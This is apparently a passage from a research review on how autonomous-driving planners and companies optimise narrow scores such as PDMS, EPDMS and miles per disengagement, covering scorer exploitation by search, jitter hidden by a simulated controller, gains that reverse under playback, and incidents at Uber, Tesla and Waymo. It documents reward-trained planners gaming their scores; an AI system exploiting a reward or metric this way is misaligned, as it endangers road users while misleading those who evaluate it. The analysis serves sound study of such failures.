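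On the difficult navhard scenes, this search raised the EPDMS of the iPad planner from 34.7 to 49.8, and that of the stronger DrivoR planner from 54.6 to 56.3. Both results used DrivoR's scorer, which was trained to grade trajectories that a planner generated freely. With two scorers trained on a fixed list of trajectories, the same search reduced DrivoR's EPDMS to 24.7 and 40.1. This is a clear case of extremal Goodhart, because one of these scorers had been nearly harmless when it only re-ranked another planner's familiar candidates but failed once the search produced unfamiliar ones.

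Xu and colleagues then stopped the search when the scorer's confidence dropped, and accepted a result only if the planner's own scorer also rated it higher. These safeguards brought the two scores back to 54.2 and 54.8, about the same as without any search. Even with DrivoR's scorer, continuing beyond five rounds lowered iPad's true EPDMS, and removing the anchor lowered both planners' scores by 4 to 5 points.

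Giving a planner more trajectories to choose from can also make the result worse. *DriveTTO* (Rao, Tang et al., 2026) added 960 candidates to the top 64 from each of six planners. The best available trajectory improved by 0.2 to 1.5 points of PDMS, but the one a single scorer selected got worse by 1.5 to 1.9 points. If, for example, one candidate in a thousand were a bad trajectory that the scorer rated above all the good ones, a pool of 64 would contain such a candidate about 6% of the time, and a pool of 1,024 about 64% of the time. Requiring a second scorer to agree raised the selected trajectory's score by 1.5 to 2.3 points, which roughly cancelled the loss.

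The full search system, which uses two scorers, raised average PDMS from 94.9 to 95.5 on NAVSIM's 12,146 standard test scenes. The original planner scored zero in 198 scenes. The search raised about 102 of these above zero but introduced about 41 new zeros, and 118 scenes lost more than 20 points. A stricter check on the final trajectory reduced the number of these large losses to 21, but then only about 11 scenes rose above zero. The system also took a median of 1.3 seconds per plan, which is too slow for a car that replans every half second.

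### From a plan to a score

Zhu and colleagues examined where a score can lose track of the driving it is meant to measure. They divide scoring into four stages, so that the score of a plan u is

S(u) = G(h(m(T(u))))

The simulator turns the plan into vehicle motion (T, execution). The scoring program computes quantities such as jerk from that motion (m, measurement), converts each quantity into a subscore (h, mapping), and combines the subscores (G, aggregation).

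A plan that weaves slightly within its lane gets about the same score as one that goes straight. The simulated controller smooths out most of the weaving, and the remaining jerk is within the scoring program's limit, so the plan gets full marks for comfort.

If D is a measured behaviour, such as peak jerk, and c = h(D) is its subscore, then by the chain rule

∂S/∂D = (∂G/∂c) · h′(D)

A small change in the behaviour leaves the score unchanged if the total omits the subscore for that behaviour, or if the subscore is flat at that point, as it is on either side of a pass-or-fail limit. The controller can also remove the behaviour before the program measures it.

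Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of leaving a criterion out of the score, using driving direction, which PDMS ignores. They took trajectories that followed the route and shifted them sideways into oncoming lanes without changing their speed. They kept 42 pairs in which both versions avoided collisions, stayed on the road, made almost equal progress and had the same time-to-collision and comfort scores. The shifted cars drove an average of 8.8 metres against the traffic, but mean PDMS differed by only 0.000019 on a scale from 0 to 1 (where 0.905 is the same as 90.5 above). A gate for driving direction would have lowered the score by 0.797. The tiny difference was expected because the pairs matched on everything that PDMS counts. It confirms that PDMS does not detect driving against traffic, but does not show that optimised planners exploit this.

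The comfort test uses thresholds that trajectories rarely fail to meet. Across 291,504 evaluations on the standard scenes, it failed 410 times, or 0.14%. One of its six checks can never fail, because the simulated car's lateral acceleration is always recorded as zero. Thresholds also produce ties. When Zhu and colleagues scored 800 candidate trajectories in each of 450 difficult scenes, 274 scenes had several candidates tied for the highest PDMS, with an average of 147 in each tie. Smooth trajectories tied with ones that turned sharply from side to side.

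The planner Plan-R1 shows the same problem in motion that a passenger would feel. After reinforcement learning on a version of nuPlan's score, its closed-loop score with non-reactive traffic rose from 0.855 to 0.889, while its average peak jerk along the direction of travel rose by 18%, from 0.77 to 0.90 m/s³. Its comfort score did not detectably change. The limit for this jerk is 4.13 m/s³, so a much larger increase would also have gone undetected. The ride was still gentle by that standard, and the planner left the road less often, so most passengers would probably accept the trade.

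To study execution, Zhu and colleagues measured heading jitter, which adds up the changes in a plan's rate of turn:

jitter = Σ |θᵢ₊₁ − 2θᵢ + θᵢ₋₁|

where θᵢ is the direction from one planned position to the next. A steady curve has no jitter. A four-second plan whose direction alternates between 5 degrees left and 5 degrees right every half second has about 2 radians. That is close to the average for DiffusionDrive v2, a diffusion planner trained by reinforcement learning.

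Replacing each intermediate position in DiffusionDrive v2's plans with the average of itself and its two neighbours removed 70 to 74% of the jitter on two sets of difficult scenes but changed PDMS by less than 0.01. NAVSIM's simulated controller, a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), had already smoothed the motion before scoring. That isn't necessarily a fault, since a real car has a controller too, but a planner can come to depend on the simulated controller's corrections, which a different controller may not make.

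### The same planners before and after reward training

Zhu and colleagues next compared released, imitation-trained versions of several planners with versions trained on rewards. One of the planners, Qwen-Drive (*Qwen-Drive-1.0*, 2026), learned from PDMS and recorded human paths. In the table, the arrows run from imitation to reinforcement learning. Direction and lane keeping are average subscores, where 1 is perfect. Tracking error is the largest distance between the plan and the simulated car.

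| Planner | PDMS | Driving direction | Lane keeping | Heading jitter (radians) | Tracking error (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, 2 billion parameters | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.980 → 0.967 | 0.860 → 0.802 | 0.50 → 1.69 | 0.58 → 0.89 |
| ReCogDrive, 8 billion parameters | 0.869 → 0.903 | 0.980 → 0.974 | 0.857 → 0.832 | 0.64 → 1.56 | 0.58 → 0.98 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.987 → 0.985 | 0.863 → 0.851 | 0.48 → 0.55 | 0.61 → 0.56 |
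| DiffusionDrive, v1 to v2 | 0.881 → 0.909 | 0.981 → 0.968 | 0.860 → 0.840 | 0.62 → 1.99 | 0.58 → 1.24 |
| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.946 → 0.963 | 0.813 → 0.827 | 0.99 → 0.78 | 0.74 → 0.75 |

PDMS rose for every planner. In both sizes of ReCogDrive and in DiffusionDrive, direction and lane keeping declined, and heading jitter more than doubled. The controller smoothed out much of the plans' roughness. In the smaller ReCogDrive, the average peak acceleration in the plan rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s², while the simulated car's peak along its direction of travel rose only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s².

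Qwen-Drive's paths stayed smooth, but its planned speed became uneven. The average peak braking in its plans rose from 0.66 to 1.88 m/s², compared with 0.43 m/s² for human drivers, but the simulated car braked at only 0.53 m/s². Zhu and colleagues smoothed the planned speed without changing the path. This nearly halved the largest change in speed and lowered PDMS by only 0.0002.

NoRD is the counterexample, because its score rose most and nearly everything else improved or stayed about the same. It started from by far the lowest score in the table, so it had more real failures to correct. After reward training, it passed the collision and road-edge gates in 92% of scenes, up from 82%. In the scenes it passed, average progress hardly changed and its plans became slightly slower. Reward training therefore helped NoRD mainly by reducing crashes and keeping it on the road. The other planners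 already avoided these failures in most scenes, so more of their possible gains were in progress and small changes near the limits. Even after reward training, NoRD scored below the imitation-trained version of every other planner in the table.

NoRD also chooses from a vocabulary of 2,048 half-second movements. Rawal and colleagues built it by grouping recorded movements, so every piece of a plan resembles something a car did. This could explain why NoRD's plans stayed smooth, but nobody has trained the same planner without the vocabulary to check.

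These comparisons use one released version of each planner from before training and one from after. The statistical tests show that the differences are unlikely to come from the choice of test scenes, but another training run with the same reward might produce different driving behaviour. DiffusionDrive's two versions are separate releases, so the reward may not account for every difference between them.

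### Gains that reverse

Zhu and colleagues also ran the planners in closed loop, using WorldEngine, a simulator that renders new camera images as the car moves. They used 288 scenes that the simulator's creators had selected because another planner failed on them. Each drive lasted four seconds. The planner made a new plan every half second, and the surrounding traffic did not react to the car.

They ran every drive with two execution interfaces. In one, the LQR controller steered a simple simulated car along the plan, as in NAVSIM. In the other, called playback, the simulator moved the car exactly to the planned position and gave it the planned speed. Everything else was the same, including the planner's first plan in each scene. The table compares imitation with reinforcement learning for NoRD, ReCogDrive and Qwen-Drive. For TOAD, it compares DrivoR without and with search.

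| Planner | PDMS with LQR | Change | PDMS with playback | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, 2 billion parameters | 0.580 → 0.798 | +0.218 | 0.688 → 0.452 | −0.236 |
| ReCogDrive, 8 billion parameters | 0.628 → 0.786 | +0.158 | 0.690 → 0.490 | −0.200 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.697 → 0.834 | +0.136 | 0.787 → 0.398 | −0.388 |
| NoRD | 0.462 → 0.648 | +0.186 | 0.516 → 0.672 | +0.156 |
| TOAD | 0.843 → 0.916 | +0.073 | 0.761 → 0.854 | +0.093 |

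Reinforcement learning made ReCogDrive and Qwen-Drive much better or much worse depending on whether the simulator moved the car with LQR or playback. Qwen-Drive left the road in 27 scenes after training with LQR, down from 66, but in 111 with playback, up from 26. NoRD and TOAD improved with both methods.

The repeated replanning matters more than the execution of any one plan. When Zhu and colleagues kept Qwen-Drive's first plan for the whole four seconds, switching from LQR to playback changed the reward-trained planner's score by only −0.005. They then compared successive plans. If v̂ₖ(t) is the speed that plan k requests t seconds after it starts, and h is the half second between plans, the change in the car's speed under playback is

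Δv = [v̂ₖ₋₁(2h) − v̂ₖ₋₁(h)] + [v̂ₖ(h) − v̂ₖ₋₁(2h)]

The first bracket is the change in speed under the previous plan. The second is the new plan's revision of the speed for the same moment. If the previous plan would slow the car from 8 to 7.5 m/s, but the new plan sets 9.7 m/s for that moment, the first bracket is −0.5 and the second is +2.2. The car speeds up by 1.7 m/s instead of slowing down.

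In an earlier set of playback drives, 83% of the plans from Qwen-Drive's reward-trained planner had the car slowing between half a second and one second ahead, but the next plan raised the requested speed by an average of 2.2 m/s. In 196 scenes, all seven revisions raised the speed, which happened in one scene with the imitation-trained version. In one drive, the car accelerated from 4.9 to 17.1 m/s in four seconds and left the road at a junction. In the main comparison, the average revision was again about 2.2 m/s with playback, but 0.6 m/s with LQR.

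Part of this surge may come from how playback calculates speed. It uses two planned positions a tenth of a second apart, so a 10 cm error in one of them changes the speed reported to the planner by 1 m/s. When Zhu and colleagues measured the revisions over half a second instead, the average revision fell from 2.2 to 1.0 m/s but was still clearly upward.

The researchers do not know which part of the plan LQR removes to prevent the failures. Reward training may have produced variations that LQR smooths out but playback feeds back to the planner, but they have not tested this by removing the variations one at a time. They also do not claim that training selected those variations because LQR would hide them. Tracking error, the distance between the plan and the simulated car, does not explain the reversal on its own, since Qwen-Drive's tracking error improved after reward training.

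It is also unclear why NoRD and TOAD avoided the reversal. NoRD's vocabulary and TOAD's penalties for discomfort and for leaving the original trajectory are possible reasons, but testing them would require planners that differ only in these constraints. In the earlier playback drives, the scores of ReCogDrive and Qwen-Drive also fell with reactive traffic, so the failures do not depend on other cars ignoring the ego vehicle. But the direct comparison of interfaces covers only non-reactive traffic and short, difficult scenes, and Zhu and colleagues do not claim that the same reversal would happen on a real road.

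### Broader scores

One proposed remedy is to score more kinds of behaviour. EPDMS adds tests of driving direction and lane keeping, and stricter tests of comfort. When Zhu and colleagues rescored the same plans with EPDMS, the gain for the smaller ReCogDrive fell from 0.042 to 0.019, and the gain for DiffusionDrive fell from 0.029 to 0.003, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

In the full two-stage test on navhard, which includes drives from artificial positions, the combined scores of both ReCogDrive models and Qwen-Drive changed by less than 0.01. All three stayed on the road more often, but their successive plans agreed much less. Qwen-Drive's extended comfort score, which measures this agreement, fell from 0.81 to 0.34 on the original scenes. NoRD's combined score rose from 0.178 to 0.257.

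Those planners had trained on PDMS or a variant of it, so the results show that EPDMS detects problems, but not that training on EPDMS prevents them. TOAD's search results give some evidence on prevention. When TOAD searched against PDMS without its usual restraints, the top-rated candidate's average direction score fell from 0.94 to 0.91. In a version that searched against EPDMS, the direction score improved slightly.

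A broader score protects a behaviour only if the optimiser's search accounts for it. Using a single-scorer version of their search, Rao and colleagues raised the EPDMS of all six planners they tested, but extended comfort on the original scenes fell for five of them. DrivoR's scorer guided the search, and Xu and colleagues point out that it does not explicitly model extended comfort. Extended comfort also has a small weight in EPDMS.

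Developers can also close known loopholes in the reward while keeping the official score for evaluation. Waymo's Rater Feedback Score compares a plan with up to three human-rated trajectories, checking the car's position only at three and five seconds. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a planner could stray from the rated trajectories between those times, or match whichever highly rated one is easiest to copy. The study's training reward checks the position every second and combines the rated trajectories using fixed weights, so the planner can't earn the full reward by matching only one. These changes address the two loopholes the developers had already identified, and there may be others.

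### Continuous subscores

A continuous comfort score can distinguish a gentle ride from one just inside the limit. Zhu and colleagues tried three versions. The strictest is 1 minus the largest fraction of any limit that the car reaches, so a drive that reaches 40% of one limit and less of the others scores 0.6. DiffusionDrive v2 still beat v1 under all three versions. On navhard, it kept 65% of its advantage under the strictest version and 83% and 97% under the other two.

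This result does not mean that v2 drives more comfortably. Comfort is only a sixth of the weighted average in PDMS, and v2's advantage comes from other terms. All three versions also measure the car's motion after the controller has smoothed it, so they miss most of the weaving in the plan. A term for the smoothness of the plan itself would address this more directly. The experiment rescored existing plans, so it does not show how a planner would drive after training on a continuous score.

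### Staying close to human paths

The evidence for keeping planners close to human driving is mixed. Qwen-Drive's reward combines a version of PDMS with a penalty for distance from the recorded path, and each additional metre of average distance lowers the reward by as much as 20 points. Its training also restricted exploration to smooth bends and shifts, because random changes to individual points would mostly have produced jitter. These precautions seem to have kept the path smooth, since heading jitter barely rose. But they did not keep the planned speed smooth, and Qwen-Drive's score fell further under playback than any other planner's. ReCogDrive also kept an imitation term, and its gain reversed too.

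NoRD and TOAD are constrained more tightly than a planner that is penalised for its average distance from a human path. NoRD can only combine pieces of recorded motion, and TOAD searches near a trajectory that the planner already rates highly. Under the penalty, a planner can still move further from the human path if that raises its score enough, and it can vary its speed unevenly while staying close to the path. This may explain why such penalties did not prevent the reversal, but two planners are too few to separate the effect of these constraints from the other differences between them.

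*Sometimes You Gotta Run Before You Can Walk* (2026) first trains on PDMS alone, then switches to a reward for safety and for finishing near the human driver's endpoint. An unsafe plan earns nothing under the second reward. Apart from safety, that reward's planning terms depend only on where the plan ends, so they would not distinguish a smooth plan from an uneven one if both were safe and had the same endpoint.

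A planner can learn the correct side of the road without human demonstrations if its reward includes driving direction. *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025) describes one such planner, ZTRS, which learned from EPDMS rewards. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, it scored 100% for driving direction on the original navhard scenes and 95.8% on the artificial ones.

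## Narrow measures in vehicles on public roads

Companies testing or running autonomous vehicles on public roads have adjusted their software to reduce false alarms, keep up with traffic or improve a published statistic. Official records show that some of these adjustments reduced safety or led vehicles to break traffic laws. The records rarely show that anyone was optimising an explicit objective function, so most of the evidence concerns trade-offs that engineers made by hand.

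### Uber's one-second braking delay

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Event |
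|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | about 45 | The classification switches between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | The software plans to steer around an unknown object partly in its lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | The software places a bicycle directly in its path, and the one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | The delay ends, an alert sounds and the software starts a gradual slowdown |
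| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The software did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking across the road.

Uber defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or a jerk above 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software withheld braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second, but the car did not alert her when it began. If braking within the limits could still prevent the crash after the delay, the car braked. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard only to make a crash less severe. Uber told investigators that it added the delay to keep false alarms from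 causing extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres.

The limits on braking probably mattered more than the delay. Judging from the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the delay began. Stopping in that distance would have required steady braking at about 8.4 m/s². Police tests found that the car could average 9.0 m/s² on that road, but Uber limited braking to 7 m/s². Even if the car had braked immediately within Uber's limits, it would have hit her at about 35 mph, because the jerk limit of 5 m/s³ meant that braking took 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum. With the jerk limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph. These estimates ignore any mechanical lag in the brakes. The original jerk limit was close to the 4.13 m/s³ that nuPlan uses to judge whether a ride is comfortable.

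Uber's software also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever it was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Fox Business' *Uber Arizona fatality* reports that, according to the NTSB's preliminary findings, the reason was to reduce the potential for erratic behaviour, but this seems to refer to emergency braking by Uber's own software. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

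The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was streaming a video on her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight of operators among the contributing factors. It accepted that a brief delay may be reasonable in software that is still prone to errors, but found that not braking when a crash was unavoidable increased the risk of testing on public roads.

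After the crash, Uber removed the delay and allowed the car to brake to reduce the severity of a collision. It reported no increase in false alarms, although it had also lowered its maximum test speed from 45 mph to 25 mph. Uber had also improved the software's ability to recognise and track pedestrians. In a simulation of the Tempe crash, the new software identified Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. Better recognition would therefore have prevented the crash without emergency braking.

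### Uber's ride-quality target

Uber tracked how far its cars travelled between "bad experiences". Fleet Management Weekly describes this distance as a measure of smoothness that was less focused on safety. Harsh braking counted as a bad experience, according to IBTimes UK's *Leaked documents reveal how often self-driving Ubers need human intervention*.

In 2018, Business Insider interviewed seven current and former employees and reviewed internal documents. It reported that in November 2017 a member of Uber's product team had asked for no more than one bad experience per ride in a planned year-end demonstration. Two days later, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake hard or swerve sharply on its own. They later restored some of its ability to swerve, but not to brake hard.

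The timing suggests a connection, and one employee said gentler responses might also make the ride smoother. But in their email, the engineers gave safety as the reason, because a sudden manoeuvre could cause a crash if the operator did not take over in time and other drivers were not paying attention. False alarms are both dangerous and unpleasant, so the engineers could have made the same change for safety or for comfort. *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down*, a blog post, attributes the crash to the ride-quality target, but the NTSB's statement of probable cause does not mention ride quality.

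A count of harsh braking is a poor guide to whether a car should brake. Suppose that 99 of every 100 hard stops are false alarms and the other one prevents a death. Suppressing all 100 would improve the count, which doesn't include the resulting death. Knox and colleagues look for this fault, a missing attribute, in reward functions.

### Tesla's rolling stops

In October 2020, Tesla gave drivers testing its Full Self-Driving software a feature that let the car roll through an all-way stop, a junction where every approach has a stop sign, at up to 5.6 mph. Tesla described the feature in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator.

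The driver had to enable the feature, and the car had to be travelling below 5.6 mph as it approached the all-way stop. Visibility had to be good, and every road into the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. The software also had to detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. If any condition was not met, the car stopped completely.

These conditions would make many rolling stops harmless, but they depend on the car detecting everyone near the junction. A full stop gives the car more time to notice a cyclist emerging from behind a parked van. Tesla acknowledged that failing to stop could increase the risk of a collision. After two meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, it agreed to disable the feature through a software update. The recall covered 53,822 vehicles.

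Tesla knew of no crashes, injuries or deaths related to the feature. The filing does not give the number of rolling stops, so it is hard to know how reassuring this is. If drivers had made a million of them, each with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a crash, there would be a 37% chance of no crashes.

The filing also gives no reason for introducing the feature, and nothing in it suggests that an optimiser produced the behaviour. A planner tuned on nuPlan's score could still learn similar behaviour, because rolling through a junction increases progress and nuPlan does not check stop signs. A later recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085*, covered other Tesla manoeuvres that could break local traffic laws or customs, such as leaving a turn-only lane to continue straight ahead.

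### Waymo's more assertive driving

Waymo's cars were once known in San Francisco for being too cautious. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) reports that the company has been trying to make them "confidently assertive". Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that overly passive cars disrupt traffic and that Waymo had to make the change to expand in such a busy city. For example, a Waymo car will now cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck.

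Residents and police described other behaviour that is harder to defend. One car made an illegal U-turn in front of police officers, another changed lanes without signalling, and a third accelerated as soon as a pedestrian had passed in front of it. Ludwick declined to discuss specific incidents, so it is unclear which, if any, resulted from the new approach. Wilkins argues in *Waymo Has Been Reprogramming Its Robotaxis to Drive More Aggressively* that the change undermines Waymo's claim to safety. He infers this from Bindley's reporting, and a few anecdotes can't show whether crashes became more common.

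Too much caution can also be dangerous. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars blocked streets when they stalled at traffic lights that had gone dark. They delayed one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes, according to HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*.

### The school-bus recall

In autumn 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped to let children on or off, which is illegal in Texas. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the Austin school district had documented 19 cases. In one of them, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

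Waymo explained the fault in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had features to keep cars from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions related to the fault. It updated all 3,067 affected vehicles in November so that keeping out of the way no longer took priority over staying stopped for a school bus.

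Neither the filing nor Bindley's article links the recall to the push for assertiveness or to the tuning of an objective function. The dates overlap, because the faulty release reached most cars in mid-September 2025, the month several of Bindley's witnesses noticed bolder driving. Both changes also involved keeping out of other people's way. But the school-bus feature was meant to make the cars defer to other vehicles, and Waymo blames the new prediction method for triggering that feature at the wrong time. The recall is therefore good evidence that two reasonable goals can conflict, but it only weakly supports the idea that more assertive tuning caused the violations.

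In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether the update had worked, because most of the reported violations had happened after Waymo finished installing it. The Straits Times quotes Waymo as saying that the company has made significant improvements and received no citations since March 2026.

At least one of the later violations had a different cause. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes a Waymo car that stopped for a bus in Austin on January 12, 2026. The car sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus's signals were active, the worker answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

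HeadTopics lists other problems with Waymo's cars in 2026, including driving into closed construction zones and a flooded road, but does not attribute them to tuning. In another case, a car hit a nine-year-old girl in a school zone, causing minor injuries. The car was travelling at about 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, so a measure that checks only the speed limit would have given it a perfect score. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough.

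### Miles per disengagement

A disengagement happens when a safety driver takes over from the software or the software hands back control. Miles per disengagement is the distance driven autonomously divided by the number of disengagements. Waymo (2019) explained in a blog post that California required companies with testing permits to report their disengagements every year. Waymo's figure for 2018 was 11,017 miles per disengagement.

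The average distance between disengagements depends heavily on which disengagements a company counts. In early 2017, Uber's cars travelled about 0.8 miles between interventions of any kind, according to Fleet Management Weekly. They travelled about 200 miles between interventions needed to prevent a serious accident, according to Fortune (2017), which is about 250 times as far.

Robbie Miller, a former Uber manager, accused companies of exploiting this. The Truth About Cars' *Uber Whistleblower* (2019) quotes him as saying they used "absurd definitions" that erased thousands of safety-related disengagements. Axios' *By the numbers* (2019) warns against comparing companies, because each company reported its own data.

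Choosing easier roads raises the average miles per disengagement too. Suppose a car has one disengagement per 1,000 miles in cities and one per 20,000 miles on motorways. If it drives half its miles on each, it averages about 1,900 miles per disengagement. If motorways make up 90% of its miles, the average rises to about 6,900, although the software hasn't changed.

Discouraging safety drivers from taking over is a dangerous way to improve the figure. After the Tempe crash, Uber acknowledged that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives", Business Insider reported. Employees judged on miles without human help might hesitate to take control when they should. Pressure to drive more miles may also have affected staffing. About five months before the crash, Uber cut the operators in each car from two to one, which allowed it to run more test cars. The NTSB found that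 the change removed a layer of protection.

Disengagements can still help engineers find faults if the roads, definitions and instructions to drivers stay the same, but they do not apply to a robotaxi with no safety driver. The nearest equivalent is a request for remote help, but as in the January school-bus case, a car can request help at the right moment and still do the wrong thing.

### Crash rates compared with human drivers

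Crash rates are harder to manipulate because a serious crash counts whether or not someone intervened. Waymo reported that its vehicles had 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers, and Bindley puts its driverless mileage at 100 million miles in December 2025. By November 2026, the company was claiming 95% fewer serious-injury crashes, according to HeadTopics.

The change from 91% to 95% may mean little, because serious crashes are rare. If human drivers would have had 22 serious crashes over the same distance, a 91% reduction would mean that Waymo had two, and a 95% reduction would mean that it had one. With two crashes, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 67% to 99%. Even the low end would be a large improvement on human driving, if the benchmark is fair.

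A fair benchmark has to come from similar roads, weather and times of day. Robotaxis that mostly drive on city streets should have fewer deadly crashes than a national average that includes fast rural roads. The benchmark also has to account for unreported minor crashes by human drivers, although underreporting matters less for serious injuries.

A fleet-wide crash rate also combines many software versions, so it can't show whether a particular change, such as more assertive driving, made the cars safer. And it omits dangerous behaviour that doesn't cause a crash, such as the incidents behind the 12 school-bus citations in Waymo's recall filing.

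### Why fatal crashes are too rare to tune against

People most want to prevent deaths, but a developer can't collect enough fatal crashes to compare two versions of a planner. Human drivers in the US have about one fatal crash per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower. By 2026, Waymo had driven more than 200 million miles. At the human rate, a fleet would still have about a 14% chance of driving 200 million miles without a fatal crash.

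Choosing between two settings takes far more driving. If their crash rates per mile are r₁ and r₂, the distance needed with each setting for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, is about

miles = 7.85 × (r₁ + r₂) / (r₁ − r₂)²

If one planner setting has one fatal crash per 100 million miles and another has 20% fewer, detecting the difference takes about 35 billion miles of driving with each setting. A fleet of 3,000 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would take about 235 years to test one setting. If both fatal crash rates were a tenth as high, the test would take ten times as long.

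Changes in more common events take less driving to detect. If injury crashes are 100 times as frequent as fatal ones, the same fleet could test a setting in a little over two years, which is still too slow for tuning. If hard braking happens once every 1,000 miles, the fleet could detect a 20% reduction in less than a day. But a reduction in hard braking might mean that the car anticipates hazards better, or that it fails to brake hard when it should, as Uber's test car did.

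## Where simulators differ from the road

Developers compare planner settings mainly in simulation because road driving is too slow for testing most of them. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, by Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), defines the simulation-to-reality gap as the difference between what happens in simulation and what happens in the corresponding real situation. Tuning can still identify the best setting despite this gap. For example, if a simulator makes every setting look 10% worse than it is, the best one still ranks first. Errors do harm when they favour some settings over others. In the steering-gain example, the simulator understated jerk, which made high gains look better than they were.

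### False confidence and false alarms

Simulation gives false confidence when a planner passes its simulated tests but fails on the road. Suppose a simulated lidar always detects a dark car at 80 metres, while the real one detects it at 40 metres in heavy rain. A planner that needs 60 metres to stop will pass every simulated test but may crash on the road in heavy rain.

A false alarm is a simulated failure that would not happen on the road. For example, if the ego vehicle waits two seconds longer at a junction than the recorded human did, a replayed car may hit it from behind, although a real driver would have waited.

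False confidence is more dangerous, but false alarms do more harm in tuning than in ordinary testing. An engineer who watches the rear-end crash can dismiss it, whereas an optimiser counts it as real and adjusts the planner to set off sooner.

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, found that simulation can both miss real failures and produce failures that don't occur with the real car. They ran each test with a small-scale car on an indoor track and with a digital copy of it. The harder layout had one obstacle on a bend and another just after it. On this layout, a modular driving system, which located obstacles with a depth sensor and then planned a path round them, completed all eight simulated runs but failed four of eight real ones. An end-to-end network, which turned camera images directly into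 driving commands, failed all five simulated runs but none of the five real ones.

To find the cause of the modular system's failures, the team gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles. The system then completed all eight runs on the real track, as well as in simulation, so the fault lay in sensing. Adjusting the planner in response to the failures would have meant compensating for a sensor problem absent from the simulator. With only eight runs of each kind, four failures would all fall in the same group by chance about 8% of the time. However, the system also failed four of eight runs when the team drove the real car and inserted virtual obstacles into its real sensor data.

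The simulated images caused the end-to-end network's false alarm. The network, which was trained only on real images, still failed all five runs when it steered the real car using simulated images, but it passed all five using real images with virtual objects added. In a second room, the error was reversed, and the network passed all three simulated runs but failed all three real ones. A developer therefore could not have corrected its simulated results by a fixed amount.

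### The components of a simulated test

Lambertenghi and colleagues divide a test into six components: the scenario, other road users, perception, localisation, actuation, and the computer that runs the driving software. Each can be real or simulated. In a vehicle-in-the-loop test, for example, a real car responds to virtual traffic.

The **scenario** covers the road and conditions such as weather. Developers write scenarios by hand, generate them from ranges of parameters, or reconstruct them from recordings and crash reports. The mix of scenes can be wrong even if every road is accurate. The rule-based planner PDM-Closed scores 92 on nuPlan's mostly routine scenes and 42 on the rare, difficult ones in InterPlan. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to hand-designed logic that developers tuned for one kind of driving.

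**Other road users.** Different kinds of simulated traffic can push the same parameter in opposite directions. If simulated drivers always brake for a car that pulls out in front of them, small gaps appear safe, and the tuner sets the planner to accept them. If they never brake, the tuner sets the planner to wait for gaps much larger than a real driver would need.

**Perception.** Some simulators give the planner the exact position of every object, while others generate camera images or lidar data for the driving software to interpret. With exact positions, a planner can safely pass parked cars with a 30 cm gap, but on the road a 40 cm sensing error could make it hit one. Perfect labels also hide errors that develop over time. A simulator that always identified Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian would not have shown Uber's engineers that their software discarded her earlier positions whenever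 it reclassified her. Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, considered perception particularly hard to test because many environmental factors affect it and its errors carry through to planning and control.

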